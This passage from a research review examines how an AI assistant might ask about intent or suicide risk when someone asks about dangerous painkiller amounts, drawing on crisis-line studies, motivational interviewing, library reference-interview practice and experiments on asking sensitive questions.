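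Helpers didn't ask about suicidal thoughts in about half of the observed crisis-line calls (723 of 1,431), according to Joiner and colleagues (2007), who proposed standards for assessing risk on the Lifeline. They argue that crisis lines lose much of their special value if staff are reluctant to ask about suicide persistently. Observers also judged 15.6% of calls to be below a minimum acceptable standard, for reasons such as a lack of empathy or respect. In six calls, the helper's conduct endangered the caller, rather than a direct question about suicide. In four of these, the helper told the caller to go ahead and kill himself, and in the other two, the research team had to start a rescue because the helper hadn't.

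Asking became more common in at least part of the system. Hoffberg and colleagues describe a study of 241 calls to ten Californian hotlines in 2014. Responders at centres in the national Lifeline network asked about current suicidal thoughts in 77% of calls, compared with 52% at other centres. Callers' distress was also more likely to fall at the network's centres (odds ratio 2.72). The centres probably differed in other ways, such as training, so these figures don't show that asking reduced distress. But if asking made callers much more distressed, one would not expect this pattern.

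A randomised trial gives better evidence about how counsellors should handle the subject. Gould and others staggered the introduction of a course called Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training across the national network, and observers monitored 1,507 calls in 2008 and 2009. Callers who spoke to trained counsellors were more likely to become less suicidal during the call (odds ratio 1.74), less overwhelmed (1.46) and more hopeful (1.35). Trained counsellors were also more likely to explore callers' reasons for living. The trial tested a whole course, so it can't isolate the effect of asking about suicide, but it suggests that trained counsellors can talk about suicide at length without making callers feel worse.

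Callers seem to value the safety assessment as well as the counsellor's warmth. In Gould (2025), *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline*, nearly 98% of the suicidal callers interviewed said that their call had helped, and 88.1% said it had stopped them from killing themselves. They were more likely to see the call as effective when they thought the counsellor had connected with them, solved problems with them, and assessed and managed their safety. But callers who resented the questions may have been less willing to be interviewed, and those who felt helped may have remembered the whole call more kindly.

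The research on crisis lines is generally weak. Hoffberg and colleagues judged 80% of the 33 studies in their review to be at high risk of bias. Only three studies covered online chat and none covered text messaging, the two formats most like a conversation with an AI assistant.

### Asking everyone or asking on suspicion

Many counsellors elsewhere wait for a reason to ask. For *Depression stigma and management of suicidal callers* (2019), Heinz, Mergl and colleagues surveyed 893 counsellors at Germany's main crisis hotline, Telefonseelsorge, which doesn't require a standard risk assessment. They asked when counsellors pose concrete questions about suicide:

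| When the counsellor asks | Share of counsellors |
|---|---|
| In every call | 1 person |
| On becoming suspicious | 36.3% |
| When the evidence grows during the call | 37.6% |
| Only if the caller mentions suicide | 25.6% |
| Never | 3 people |

About 26% therefore never ask, or wait for the caller to raise the subject. Counsellors who rated themselves as very well informed about suicide were less likely to wait (15.9%) than those who considered themselves less well informed (33.3%). Only 10.5% of the hotline's counsellors took part, and the researchers suspect that well-informed and motivated ones were more likely to do so. If they are right, the true share who wait for the caller could be higher.

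Waiting for suspicion before asking about suicide spares most callers a grim question, but it also makes the question a sign that the counsellor is worried. Suppose that 20 of every 100 callers sound suicidal, and a counsellor asks 16 of them and 8 of the other 80. Two-thirds of the callers who are asked sounded suicidal, so a caller who knows this can infer that they probably said something worrying. If the counsellor asks all 100, callers can't infer from the question what the counsellor thinks of them.

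The 988 Lifeline gives a similar reason for its rule. The person has contacted a service whose mission is suicide prevention, and "for that reason alone" the counsellor has to ask. The counsellor would ask the same question if the person had called about a breakup or an unpaid bill, which should make it less of an accusation. This is an inference, though, because the call studies didn't compare how callers felt about routine questions with how they felt about questions prompted by suspicion.

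It also works only if counsellors ask everyone and the caller knows they do. Heinz and colleagues cite two earlier studies, one of American calls and one of British callers, in which only 50% to 60% of conversations included a risk assessment even though the services required it. Counsellors probably skip the question with callers who sound fine, so the callers who are asked are again mostly those who sound suicidal.

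Routine questions can also damage trust, because they can sound like a form. The National Elf Service reports that young people have found risk assessment tools inflexible, and that clinicians worry about blunt questions hurting their rapport with patients. A counsellor who reads out the two 988 questions in the first ten seconds might not sound accusing but could still put the caller off. This is presumably why the policy begins with engagement.

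Crisis counsellors do ask people why they feel suicidal, but later in the conversation. When Heinz and colleagues asked how counsellors had responded to their most recent suicidal caller, the most common answer, at 59.2%, was that they had asked about the reasons for the caller's suicidal feelings. One of the British staff whom Williams and colleagues interviewed asks, "Why are you feeling like this?" By then the person has already disclosed the hardest part, and they aren't explaining themselves to get an answer. Asking a stranger "why" when they have just typed a question about painkillers would come before any disclosure and might well prevent it.

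### What an honest answer can cost

Answering yes can have serious consequences, however tactfully the counsellor asks. Under the 988 policy, a counsellor who judges that someone is at imminent risk must first try to get them to help secure their own safety, and look for the least invasive way to secure it. Imminent risk means the person is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves very soon unless somebody acts. If the person can't or won't cooperate, or if an attempt is already under way, the counsellor may have to send emergency services "with or without" their consent. Supervisors must be available to advise, and they review every dispatch afterwards.

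Saying yes to suicidal thoughts doesn't by itself lead a crisis line to send emergency services. But callers may not know what does, and responders do come to some people's homes. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2016) examined 491 reports of calls in which the helper had judged the caller to be at imminent risk. Helpers got callers to collaborate in keeping themselves safe on 76.4% of these calls, and sent emergency services without the caller's collaboration on 24.6%. Because these figures cover only the most dangerous calls, they can't be used to estimate how often police are sent to ordinary callers who admit to suicidal thoughts.

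In its 2024 explanation of why it may involve the police, 988 Lifeline acknowledges that officers are armed and that encounters with people in distress can end in injury or death. It also acknowledges that an involuntary intervention can cause trauma and shame, leave someone with ambulance and hospital bills, and deter them from seeking help again. The network keeps the option because people who want to die are usually ambivalent, and it argues that someone who calls a suicide prevention line probably has some wish to live. Its other reason is that extreme distress, psychosis or drugs can stop people from seeing alternatives.

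That is a good argument for rescuing people, but callers still have an incentive to lie. Nugent and colleagues noticed the same problem in medical research. If a study expels anyone who admits to suicidal thoughts, participants who want to stay may hide them, so the rule can make the study less safe. Similarly, a caller who badly wants to talk but dreads the police has a reason to answer no.

Samaritans, the British listening service, resolves the dilemma differently. According to Williams and colleagues, it aims to prevent suicide but holds that callers have the autonomy to decide for themselves. Heinz and colleagues describe the wider Samaritan movement as relying on non-directive listening, anonymity and secrecy, and as not consistently requiring counsellors to intervene against a caller's wishes. Callers therefore risk less by answering honestly, but a counsellor may have to stay on the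 line with someone they could have tried to rescue. No study has settled which policy saves more lives. This would be very hard to test, because when callers hide their intentions and later die, their deaths aren't counted as failures of asking about suicide.

The British helpline staff try to reduce the fear by telling callers when they might have to break confidentiality, what details they store and whom they would call. Some callers still beg, "Please don't contact the Police", and some refuse to share personal details, without which the helpline can't send anyone. A Canadian suicide prevention platform may have run into the same reluctance. Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues (2026) report in *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* that many users dropped out when the platform asked for personal information. They don't say why, and some users may simply have disliked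 filling in forms.

### Asking people who never called a crisis line

The 988 rule is based on the person having contacted a suicide prevention service. Someone who asks a general assistant about painkillers has not done that, let alone someone who wants help with a spreadsheet. Asking every user about suicide in every conversation would be absurd.

An assistant could still make the question impersonal, as the rule does, by tying it to a topic. It could ask everyone who wants to know how many tablets are dangerous, and tell them that everyone gets the question. A nurse, a novelist and a parent would all be asked the same thing, and none would have to wonder what they had done to look suspicious. This would be honest only if the assistant asked consistently, even when the wording didn't seem desperate.

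The evidence that asking does no harm transfers fairly well to an assistant, because Gould's students, like the assistant's users, hadn't called a crisis line, and most of them weren't depressed. The evidence about hang-ups transfers less well, because crisis counsellors have several minutes to build rapport before they ask, while the painkiller question may be the user's first and last message. In that case the assistant should give the cautious answer before it asks. It should also remember that it has asked, so that a nurse who looks up doses every night isn't asked every time. Kivelä and colleagues' results are also a reason not to keep asking someone who is suicidal.

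An assistant will find it hardest to copy what a crisis line does after someone says yes. A 988 counsellor can stay on the line, work through a safety plan and, if necessary, send someone. An assistant that asks "Are you thinking about suicide?" and responds to a yes with a phone number and a refusal has asked the question the policy requires without giving the support that is meant to follow. The assistant should also be able to tell the person truthfully who might learn of their answer.

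## Motivational interviewing and library practice: learning a purpose without asking why

Addiction counsellors and reference librarians often need to know what someone is trying to do, and both professions have learned to be wary of asking "why". Counsellors mostly replace the question with guesses and invitations to talk, while librarians reword it or explain why they are asking. Counsellors have much more data, but the librarians' position is closer to an AI assistant's, because people come to a library desk for information and don't expect to explain themselves.

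### How motivational interviewing works

William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed motivational interviewing for people who have mixed feelings about changing something, such as how much they drink. The counsellor encourages clients to give their own reasons for changing, because people who hear those reasons from someone else tend to argue back. SAMHSA's *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019), a US government guide for counsellors, warns against the "righting reflex", the urge to direct the client towards a particular change.

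An assistant gives in to the same urge if it answers the painkiller question with "Please don't do anything to hurt yourself." The nurse would be baffled, and the person in crisis might respond with reasons to do it. The counsellor's patience suits decisions that people can take their time over, but the parent with the open bottle needs directions quickly.

Another mistake is the question-and-answer trap, in which the counsellor asks a series of closed questions and the client gives short answers. SAMHSA warns that this can feel like an interrogation, and that it makes the counsellor the expert and the client a passive recipient. Berg adds in *Traps to Engagement* that the relationship becomes increasingly hierarchical. An assistant could fall into the same trap by asking reasonable questions about the task. "Which painkiller?", "What strength?", "How many?" and "Who took them?" could together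 sound like a police interview.

Counsellors avoid the trap partly by asking open questions, the kind that drew longer answers in the emergency department. "Tell me about..." also counts as an open question, although it is phrased as an instruction. Counsellors still ask some closed questions, and SAMHSA accepts that screening sometimes requires them, so the method doesn't rule out asking "Are you thinking about suicide?"

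The more distinctive technique is the reflection, in which the listener states what they think the speaker means. In SAMHSA's example, a client says that he drinks because he is lonely. The counsellor considers what "lonely" might mean (a dead spouse, trouble making friends, nothing to say to his family) and checks each possibility against what the client has said before. The counsellor then picks the most likely one and says, "You drink because it is hard for you to make friends." If the client adds detail, the guess was probably right, and if he corrects it, the counsellor guesses again.

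The guide also has a sample conversation with a man called Jerry, who starts by saying that his wife thinks he drinks too much. The counsellor reflects this and asks what concerns *him* about it. Jerry says he isn't sure he is concerned. A few reflections later, he says that he feels awful in the mornings and has trouble remembering things, and that this is "kind of scary". The counsellor never asks why he drinks. The guide then gives an alternative version in which the counsellor responds to Jerry's "I don't think I'm an alcoholic" by proposing an assessment to find out, and Jerry says that isn't what he came for. The conversation illustrates the method but isn't evidence for it, since the same person presumably wrote both parts.

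Counsellors also ask permission before they give advice or raise an awkward subject. In one example in the *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2015), a counsellor asks whether it would be all right to talk about smoking, and adds, "I know you didn't come here to talk about that." The same sentence would suit an assistant that wants to ask about suicide after someone asks about tablets.

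### "Why do you want to know?" in three other forms

An assistant could use each of these techniques in place of its intent question:

| Technique | What the assistant might write |
|---|---|
| Reflection | "It sounds as if someone may have taken too many." |
| Open question | "What's going on with the tablets?" |
| Request for permission | "Would it be all right if I asked what's happened? You don't have to say." |

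The reflection's advantage over "why" is that people can correct it without defending themselves. The nurse can write "No, I'm just checking a chart", which explains their purpose without their being asked why. The parent can write "Yes, my daughter, about ten minutes ago."

But a reflection can also mislead the assistant. Suppose it writes, "You're worried that a child has got into the tablets." A person in crisis could simply type "yes" and use the assistant's guess as a cover story. Writing "You're thinking of taking them yourself" instead avoids this but would insult or alarm nearly everyone else. The wording in the table is a compromise that mentions a danger without saying who is in it.

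A reflection also has to draw on something the person has said. Jerry's counsellor had his last sentence, and the client who said he was lonely had at least named a feeling. Someone who types "How many of these tablets are dangerous?" has said nothing about themselves, so the assistant's guess comes mostly from its own assumptions about who asks such things. An open question avoids guessing and gives the person in crisis room to say something true but incomplete, such as "I've had a terrible week."

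The request for permission works only if the person can refuse and still get help. The assistant should give the cautious answer even if the parent writes "I'd rather not say."

### How researchers code a session

Researchers have studied motivational interviewing so much partly because its techniques are easy to count. A researcher listens to a recording, divides the counsellor's speech into utterances, each a complete thought, and gives each utterance at most one label. The MITI, a manual by Moyers and colleagues, has ten labels, including Question, Simple Reflection, Complex Reflection, Giving Information, Seeking Collaboration and Confront. Seeking Collaboration covers most requests for permission. A simple reflection adds little to what the client said, while a complex one adds meaning or emphasis.

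A question and a reflection can differ by only a word or two. A client complains that her mother insists on independence but phones four times a day. "You're having a hard time figuring out what your mother really wants" is a complex reflection. Starting the same sentence with "Are you" instead of "You're" makes it a question.

Under the manual's rules, counsellors also get no credit for a reflection if they mention something the client said only to set up a question about it. The coder records only the question. By that rule, "You're asking about dangerous amounts of a painkiller. Why do you want to know?" is just a question. Many chatbots open by repeating the request, and their developers shouldn't assume that this counts as listening.

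Coders also classify a question as a Confront, rather than a question, if it is hostile enough. "You have no concerns whatsoever about your drinking?" is an example, and the category includes anything else that blames or shames the client or questions their honesty. Coders rely heavily on tone of voice to tell these apart from sincere questions and reflections. A typed message has no tone of voice, so the reader has to imagine one, and a frightened or ashamed reader may well imagine a hostile one.

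The manual rates one reflection per question as "fair" and two as "good". Moyers and colleagues say these thresholds rest on expert opinion and lack supporting data. SAMHSA labels eight reflections and five open questions in the conversation with Jerry, a ratio of 1.6, so even a scripted example of the method would fall short of "good".

The ratio would also be a poor target for an assistant. Coders count at most one question per turn, so an assistant that asked four questions in one message would score the same as one that asked a single question. And many people who ask about painkillers will send only one or two messages.

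### What clients say after questions and reflections

CASAA's *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code 4.2* explains that the MITI leaves out what clients say. Researchers who want to study clients' replies therefore use longer coding systems, which sort them into "change talk", which favours changing ("I need to quit"), "sustain talk", which favours carrying on ("All my friends smoke"), and neutral talk. Researchers can then count what clients say immediately after each kind of utterance by the interviewer.

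Apodaca, Jackson and Borsari (2016), in *Which Individual Therapist Behaviors Elicit Client Change Talk and Sustain Talk*, studied 92 college students and their eight therapists. Both change talk and sustain talk were more likely after open questions, simple reflections and complex reflections. Change talk was less likely after closed questions. Only affirmation, which means pointing out something good about the client, increased change talk and reduced sustain talk.

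That result is mixed for a counsellor who wants clients to talk themselves into changing. It is more encouraging for an assistant, because both techniques got students to say more about the subject, whichever side they took. An assistant needs to hear something about the person's situation, but doesn't need them to take a particular side.

Apodaca and colleagues also found that change talk was less likely after the therapist gave information. People who have just received information may not go on to talk about themselves, which complicates the advice to give a cautious answer before asking anything. The cautious answer should still come first when someone may have swallowed tablets, but the assistant probably shouldn't expect the person to volunteer much afterwards unless it invites them to.

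Two other studies give percentages. In *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Smoking Cessation*, which covers 109 sessions with heart patients, change talk followed 76% of reflections about quitting and 66% of questions about quitting. Sustain talk followed 58% of both reflections and questions about continuing to smoke. So whether the counselor focused on quitting or on continuing to smoke mattered more than whether they used a reflection or a question.

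Even the ten-point advantage may not be due to the reflections. A counsellor can only reflect what a client has already said, so a reflection about quitting usually follows a remark about quitting, and the client may just have kept talking about it. A counsellor can ask about quitting before the client has mentioned it. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign counsellors to reflect or ask at the same point in a conversation.

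The other study, *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence*, covers 66 sessions with people who have schizophrenia. When therapists asked about not taking medication, 58% of replies favoured not taking it and 8% favoured taking it. When questions raised both sides, 36% of replies favoured taking it, 19% favoured not taking it and 45% were neutral. Affirmations, and statements stressing that the decision was the patient's, got neutral replies about nine times out of ten. The pattern was similar in *The Language of Change Among Individuals With Mild Intellectual Disability*, where change talk mainly followed questions and reflections about changing, and the broader category of recommended techniques made almost no difference to it (odds ratio 1.02).

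These results are a reason to be careful with any leading question. People tend to talk about whatever the listener has just raised, and an assistant can't tell from the reply alone how much of it was the person's own idea.

### Weak links to what clients do later

Getting people to talk is useful to a counsellor only if it helps them change. *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) pooled 36 studies, most of them about alcohol or other drugs, with 3,025 participants in total. The table shows correlations, which run from -1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

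| What the studies compared | Pooled correlation |
|---|---|
| Number of recommended techniques and amount of change talk | 0.55 |
| Number of recommended techniques and amount of sustain talk | 0.40 |
| Number of discouraged techniques, such as confronting, and amount of sustain talk | 0.16 |
| Share of techniques that were recommended and share of change talk | 0.11 |
| Share of reflections that were complex and share of change talk | 0.05 |
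| Ratio of reflections to questions and share of change talk | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Share of change talk and later risky behaviour | -0.16 |
| Amount of sustain talk and later risky behaviour | 0.19 |
| Counsellor's empathy and later risky behaviour | -0.04 (not significant) |

The two largest correlations are the least informative because they are based on counts, and a longer session tends to contain both more reflections and more client statements. Magill and colleagues acknowledge this, though they don't think it explains the whole relationship. When they use proportions instead of counts, the correlation drops from 0.55 to 0.11.

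The links to later behaviour are also small. A correlation of -0.16 means the balance of change talk accounts for less than 3% of the variation in how people behaved afterwards. The amount of change talk on its own had almost no correlation with later behaviour (-0.01). None of these studies are experiments, so clients who were going to cut down anyway may have talked more about it.

The well-known ratio of reflections to questions has the weakest support of all. SAMHSA tells counsellors that a higher ratio "consistently predicts positive client outcomes", citing a 2016 review by Romano and Peters. Magill and colleagues found no significant link between the ratio and the share of change talk. They didn't test the ratio against later behaviour, so the two claims don't strictly contradict each other. But if a higher ratio doesn't change what clients say in the session, it is hard to see how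 it would reliably change what they do months later. A developer who trained an assistant to produce two reflections for every question would be following a convention rather than a well-supported finding.

The null results are limited evidence because the counsellors in these trials had extensive training and supervision, and their empathy scores averaged 4.3 out of 5. If nearly every counsellor is empathetic, a study can't show what happens when one isn't. Confrontation was also rare, which makes its correlation with sustain talk more striking. An assistant that accuses people would be well outside the range of behaviour in these studies.

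In randomised trials, motivational interviewing as a whole reduces substance use modestly compared with no treatment, by about 0.2 standard deviations over the following months. Compared with other active treatments, the difference is close to zero. Nearly all of this evidence is of low or very low certainty. More importantly for an assistant, the trials usually measure outcomes such as drinking and drug use, not whether clients trusted the counsellor or disclosed something they would otherwise have hidden. The closest evidence on trust and disclosure comes from SAMHSA, which reports, citing the same 2016 review, that the counsellor's general manner is associated with more self-disclosure and cooperation.

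### Police interviews with terrorism suspects

Getting terrorism suspects to disclose things is a harder test of the counsellor's approach than getting addiction clients to do so, because suspects have strong reasons to keep quiet, while addiction clients often want help.

Alison, Alison and colleagues (2013), in *Why Tough Tactics Fail and Rapport Gets Results*, studied 418 video-recorded interviews (about 288 hours) by 58 British police interviewers. Every suspect was later convicted of a terrorism offence. The researchers scored the interviewers on five qualities adapted from motivational interviewing: respecting the suspect's autonomy, acceptance, empathy, adapting to what the suspect said, and drawing out the suspect's own views. They also scored how the interviewer and suspect behaved towards each other, and how much useful information the suspect gave about people, places, actions,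 times and motives.

Interviewers who scored higher on the five qualities faced suspects who behaved more constructively, and those suspects gave more information. When interviewers were even slightly hostile, demeaning or otherwise difficult, suspects behaved worse and gave less. As with the crisis-line calls, the study can't show that the interviewers' manner caused this. Experiments that assign interviewers to an accusatory or a neutral style are better evidence of cause. But the study does show that suspects sometimes disclosed a lot to people who were openly investigating them.

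An assistant could copy one part of this fairly easily. Suspects have a right to silence, so a police interviewer who says "It's up to you whether you talk to me" is telling the truth. An assistant can truthfully say the same about its own questions if it still helps people who choose not to answer.

### Neutral questions in libraries

A "reference interview" is the conversation in which a librarian works out what someone needs. The need is often hard to tell from the first request. For example, someone who asks where the medical books are may want to know whether their mother can take two drugs together.

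Library researchers have long recommended open questions for learning a user's purpose. Spink, Goodrum and Robins cite several studies, going back to the 1960s, on the benefits of such questions. In 1986, Brenda Dervin and Patricia Dewdney went further and recommended what they called neutral questions. They objected to closed questions because these make users choose from the librarian's guesses. Radford (2007) gives a librarian's example of a closed question: "Do you want the Trenton or Washington representatives?" A user who wants to know how to complain about a pothole may not want either.

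A neutral question is an open question that steers the user towards one of three subjects. These are the situation that led to the request, the gap in what the user knows, and the use they hope to make of the answer. The wordings below are illustrations:

| Subject | At a library desk | In the painkiller case |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | "How did this come up?" | "What's happened with the tablets?" |
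| Gap | "What would you like to find out about it?" | "Which part are you unsure about?" |
| Use | "How are you hoping this will help?" | "What will the answer help you decide?" |

Questions about use are intent questions, since they ask what the person means to do with the information. Librarians who follow Dervin and Dewdney still ask about purpose, but dropping the word "why" removes some of the suggestion that the request needs a defence. "What will the answer help you decide?" could still alarm a person in crisis, who may realise that the assistant is asking about their intent.

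The question about the gap is probably the most useful of the three for an assistant. It is about knowledge rather than motives, but the answers tend to reveal motives anyway. The nurse might ask about a dose by weight, the parent about whether one tablet is enough to worry about, and the novelist about how soon a character would collapse. *From Persuasion to Partnership*, a review of motivational interviewing for vets, similarly recommends that the vet first ask what the owner already knows or wants to know, then ask permission to add to it, and only then give the information. People who know the subject can fake a professional answer. But an honest person has no reason to resent being asked "Which part are you unsure about?", as they might if asked "Are you really a nurse?"

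### Giving a reason for the question

Librarians have also tried to find ways to keep asking "why." In *Asking Why Questions in the Reference Interview*, Dewdney and Michell (1997) note that librarians are often told not to ask "Why do you want this information?", even though a user's reasons can clarify what they need. They explain the problem using speech act theory, which studies what people do by saying things. For example, "Can you pass the salt?" looks like a question about ability but is a request.

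A user may hear "Why do you want this information?" as a request for details that will help with the search or as a challenge to their right to ask. A user who hears a challenge may give what Dewdney and Michell call an unproductive or even hostile response.

As remedies, they suggest neutral questions and "contextualization", which means explaining to the user what the question is for. A librarian might say, "We have leaflets for parents and textbooks for nurses. If you tell me what it's for, I'll know which to get." The user no longer has to wonder whether the librarian disapproves, because the librarian has given a good reason for asking.

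An assistant can do this too:

- For a task question: "The danger depends a lot on body weight. Who might have taken it?"
- For a safety question: "I ask everyone who mentions this, because some people who ask are thinking about suicide. Are you?"
- For an intent question: "Parents, nurses and writers need different things from me here. What would be most useful to you?"

The reason for asking should come before the question. Someone who reads "Why do you want to know?" first may be offended before reaching the explanation, and in a chat they can start typing an angry reply without finishing the message.

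Dewdney and Michell's case for this is theoretical. It fits well with the two sides of "why" that conversation analysts have found in recordings, but it doesn't show how many users take offence, or how many fewer would do so after hearing a reason. A reason that is long or sounds like a legal notice could also make things worse, because people may start to suspect a problem that hadn't occurred to them.

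### When the listener might refuse

All these methods come from people whose job is to help whoever comes to them. The counsellor wants the client to change and the librarian wants to find the right book, but neither is deciding whether to withhold an answer.

The counsellor's method only partly suits an assistant, because it depends on having a direction in which to lead the client. Moyers and colleagues say their coding system is of limited value when the counsellor doesn't want to influence the client towards any particular goal. An assistant that has just received the painkiller question doesn't know whether there is anything to change. Its goal for the person in crisis is to keep them alive, but it has no goal for the novelist. It can use the counsellor's reflections and open questions to find out which of them it is talking to. The evidence on change talk becomes relevant only after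 that, and mainly for the person in crisis.

The librarian's method has a different problem because it relies on honest answers. A library user who lies about their purpose gets the wrong book, so they have a good reason to tell the truth. But when an assistant may refuse, lying can get someone help they would otherwise be denied, so the same friendly, neutral question that works at a library desk benefits the people the assistant should worry about most.

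It also becomes harder to give a truthful reason for asking. A librarian who says "So that I can find you the right information" is telling the truth. If an assistant says the same thing but is asking to decide whether to answer at all, the sentence is deceptive, and a nurse who answers openly and then gets a refusal will notice. An honest version might be "I may not be able to give you exact amounts, depending on what this is for." That is fairer, but everyone who hears it also learns what kind of reply to invent.

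An assistant can get closer to the librarian's position by deciding what it will withhold before it asks anything. For example, it might decide not to state a lethal dose to anyone in a general-purpose chat, whatever they say. It can then tell people so, give the cautious answer, and ask what else would help. People can answer honestly without losing help, and they have no reason to lie. The drawback is that no explanation would get the nurse the figure, so they would have to look it up in a clinical reference.

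## Experiments on sensitive questions between people

People dislike asking sensitive questions far more than others dislike being asked them, according to a series of experiments from American business schools. If the same is true of questions about intent, an assistant that avoids asking "Why do you want to know?" misses useful information to avoid offending the few people who would mind.

### Askers overestimate the offence

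Hart, VanEpps and Schweitzer (2021), in *The (better than expected) consequences of asking sensitive questions*, ran five experiments with 1,427 people. They gave one person in each pair a list of questions to ask the other. Some questions were mundane, such as "How do you get to work?", and others were sensitive, such as "How much is your salary?" Before the conversation, the askers predicted how uncomfortable their partners would feel. Afterwards the askers estimated how uncomfortable their partners had been, and the partners reported how they had felt. Some pairs were friends and others strangers, and they talked either in person or by text chat.

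Partners were much more comfortable with sensitive questions than the askers had predicted, and they formed about as favourable an impression of people who asked sensitive questions as of people who asked mundane ones. The askers had expected sensitive questions to make their partners very uncomfortable and to damage the relationship, and they still believed after the conversation that they had done harm.

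Some of the questions were more sensitive than the one about salary. *The Case for Asking Sensitive Questions* (2021), the researchers' article for managers, also lists "have you ever had financial problems?" and "have you ever committed a crime?" In one chat, a participant learns that their partner earns about $45,000, says "Not bad", and immediately asks whether the partner has ever had an affair. The partner says no, but a comfort rating can't show whether that was true.

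In one study, the researchers paid askers a larger bonus the more sensitive questions they asked, and most people still avoided them. *I Didn't Want to Offend You* (2019), an earlier paper by the same team, reports this reluctance face to face and in chat. In another study, askers earned money according to how their partners rated them. People who were paid to make a bad impression asked the most sensitive questions, so they evidently saw such questions as a good way to annoy someone.

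Confrontation is closer to accusation, and people seem to misjudge how others will react to it too. Dungan and Epley (2024), in *Surprisingly Good Talk*, studied recalled, imagined, simulated and actual confrontations, and found that people overestimate how badly others respond. Others may still respond badly, even if less badly than expected.

These results should make developers less sure that users will resent a question just because it feels rude to ask. They don't show whether intent questions are harmless, because asking about a sensitive topic is different from asking about a suspected motive. "How much is your salary?" is about something private, but no answer would reveal misconduct. An answer to "Have you ever committed a crime?" could, but nothing the partner had said prompted the question. "Why do you want to know?" is a response to the person's own request, so they may well wonder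 what was wrong with the request.

Hart's partners also didn't need anything from the person asking, so they could refuse to discuss their salary without losing anything. The parent with the open bottle may not get an answer if they refuse to explain why they asked. Average ratings can also be similar even when a few people minded a lot.

### Questions that presume a problem

Getting a truthful answer is harder when the other person has something to hide. Minson, VanEpps and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth*, tested how much the wording matters. In one experiment, 219 people tried to sell a used iPod that had twice frozen and lost its music. They were promised 5% of the selling price, so they had a reason to keep quiet about the fault. The "buyer" was a script that used one of three questions:

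- A general question: "What can you tell me about it?"
- A question that presumes there is no problem: "It doesn't have any problems, does it?"
- A question that presumes there is one: "What problems does it have?"

In another experiment, 101 people played hiring managers at a firm whose junior staff kept complaining about how they were treated. The managers thought they would earn an extra dollar if a job candidate accepted an offer. The candidate, who worked for the researchers, asked about the firm's culture. In two online experiments, people imagined an internship interview and answered questions about their own conduct at work. The table shows how many people admitted to the problem.

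| Problem | General question | Presumes no problem | Presumes a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty iPod | 8.1% | 61.1% | 89.0% |
| Staff complaints | 12.1% | 39.4% | 100% |
| Own sick-day misuse, gossip, or personal email at work | 0% | 18.8% | 28.0% |
| Own personal email or social media at work | 1.1% | 6.8% | 29.7% |
| Own online gaming at work | 1.1% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

Every manager who was asked "how many major complaints has your HR received" admitted there had been some complaints. Managers who were asked a general question were more likely to bring up free coffee or "Casual Jeans Fridays". These managers still rated their own honesty about as highly as the managers who had told the truth.

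This complicates the counsellors' case for open questions. In the emergency department, open questions drew out patients' conflicting feelings. But someone who wants to conceal something can use the freedom an open question gives them to change the subject. So "What's going on with the tablets?" may work well for a person in crisis who wants to talk, but badly for one who has decided not to.

Minson and colleagues think people infer from the wording how much the asker knows and how hard they are likely to press. The iPod sellers saw the buyer as more knowledgeable and more assertive after "What problems does it have?", and these impressions statistically accounted for part of the difference in honesty. An assistant may not get the same benefit, because the person in crisis who claims to be a nurse knows that the assistant can't check.

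A question that presumes a problem can also lower people's opinion of the asker, depending on how common the problem is. The hiring managers gave the candidate nearly the same rating whichever question they got (2.9, 2.7 and 2.9 out of 5), but they knew that the complaints existed, and the complaints were about the firm, not about them. In the final experiment, 500 people answered a question about their own use of work time and then rated the imagined interviewer's warmth and competence. The average rating was 4.85 after the general question, 4.30 after one that presumed they used work time for personal email or social media, and 3.77 after one that presumed they played online games. Gaming was less common, as only 25% of people in a pilot study knew someone who did it, compared with 74% for email and social media.

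The drop from 4.85 to 3.77 is large, roughly 0.9 standard deviations when calculated from the paper's test results. The interviewer gained almost nothing by asking, since hardly anyone admitted to gaming. Even the question that presumed *no* gaming lowered the rating to 4.04, so merely raising an unlikely fault can offend people.

Most people who ask how many tablets are dangerous are presumably not planning to hurt anyone. If the assistant replied "Who are you planning to give them to?", it would repeat the gaming interviewer's mistake of presuming a problem, but with a far worse accusation. That presumption makes more sense once the person has disclosed a problem. If someone writes that they have swallowed some tablets, "How many did you take?" will probably get a more honest answer than "You didn't take too many, did you?"

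The experiments also strengthen the case against asking "You're not thinking of hurting yourself, are you?" McCabe and colleagues found less disclosure after questions that invited a no, but the clinicians in their recordings chose their own wording. Minson and colleagues assigned the wording at random and found a similar pattern, although their questions were about much less painful topics. They didn't test a question like "Are you thinking about suicide?", which names the problem without presuming that it exists.

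Other research on wording is less consistent. Minson and colleagues review attempts to make admissions easier with "forgiving" phrases, which present the behaviour as normal or excusable. These phrases sometimes increased admissions and sometimes reduced them, so an assistant shouldn't count on "Lots of people ask about this" to get an honest reply. The review also cites a 2011 study in which people admitted to unethical behaviour less often when asked directly than when asked indirectly.

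A direct question can also change how people deceive. In scenario studies by Schweitzer and Croson (1999), people who imagined being asked directly were less likely to leave out the truth than people who imagined no question, but more likely to tell an outright lie. Similarly, a person in crisis who was only keeping quiet about their reasons may falsely say they are a nurse once the assistant asks.

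### Control as a sign of distrust

An intent question can also act as a condition that the person has to meet. Economists have studied how people respond to conditions in games played for money. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006), one player, the agent, chose how much to do for another, the principal. The principal could first set a minimum or leave the choice open.

Most agents did less when the principal imposed a minimum. If they had cared only about money, they would have done as little as the rules allowed, and a minimum could only have helped the principal. But an agent who would freely have given 30 points may take offence at a demand for at least 10 and give exactly 10. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a signal of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose.

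An assistant's users might do something similar with information. When asked "Why do you want to know?", a nurse who would have described the patient's weight and symptoms may just say "Work," which answers the question but tells the assistant very little. The analogy is loose, since the agents were giving up money and the nurse is only saving a few words. It is also unclear from the game how much of the effect came from distrust, because every minimum also restricted the agent's choice.

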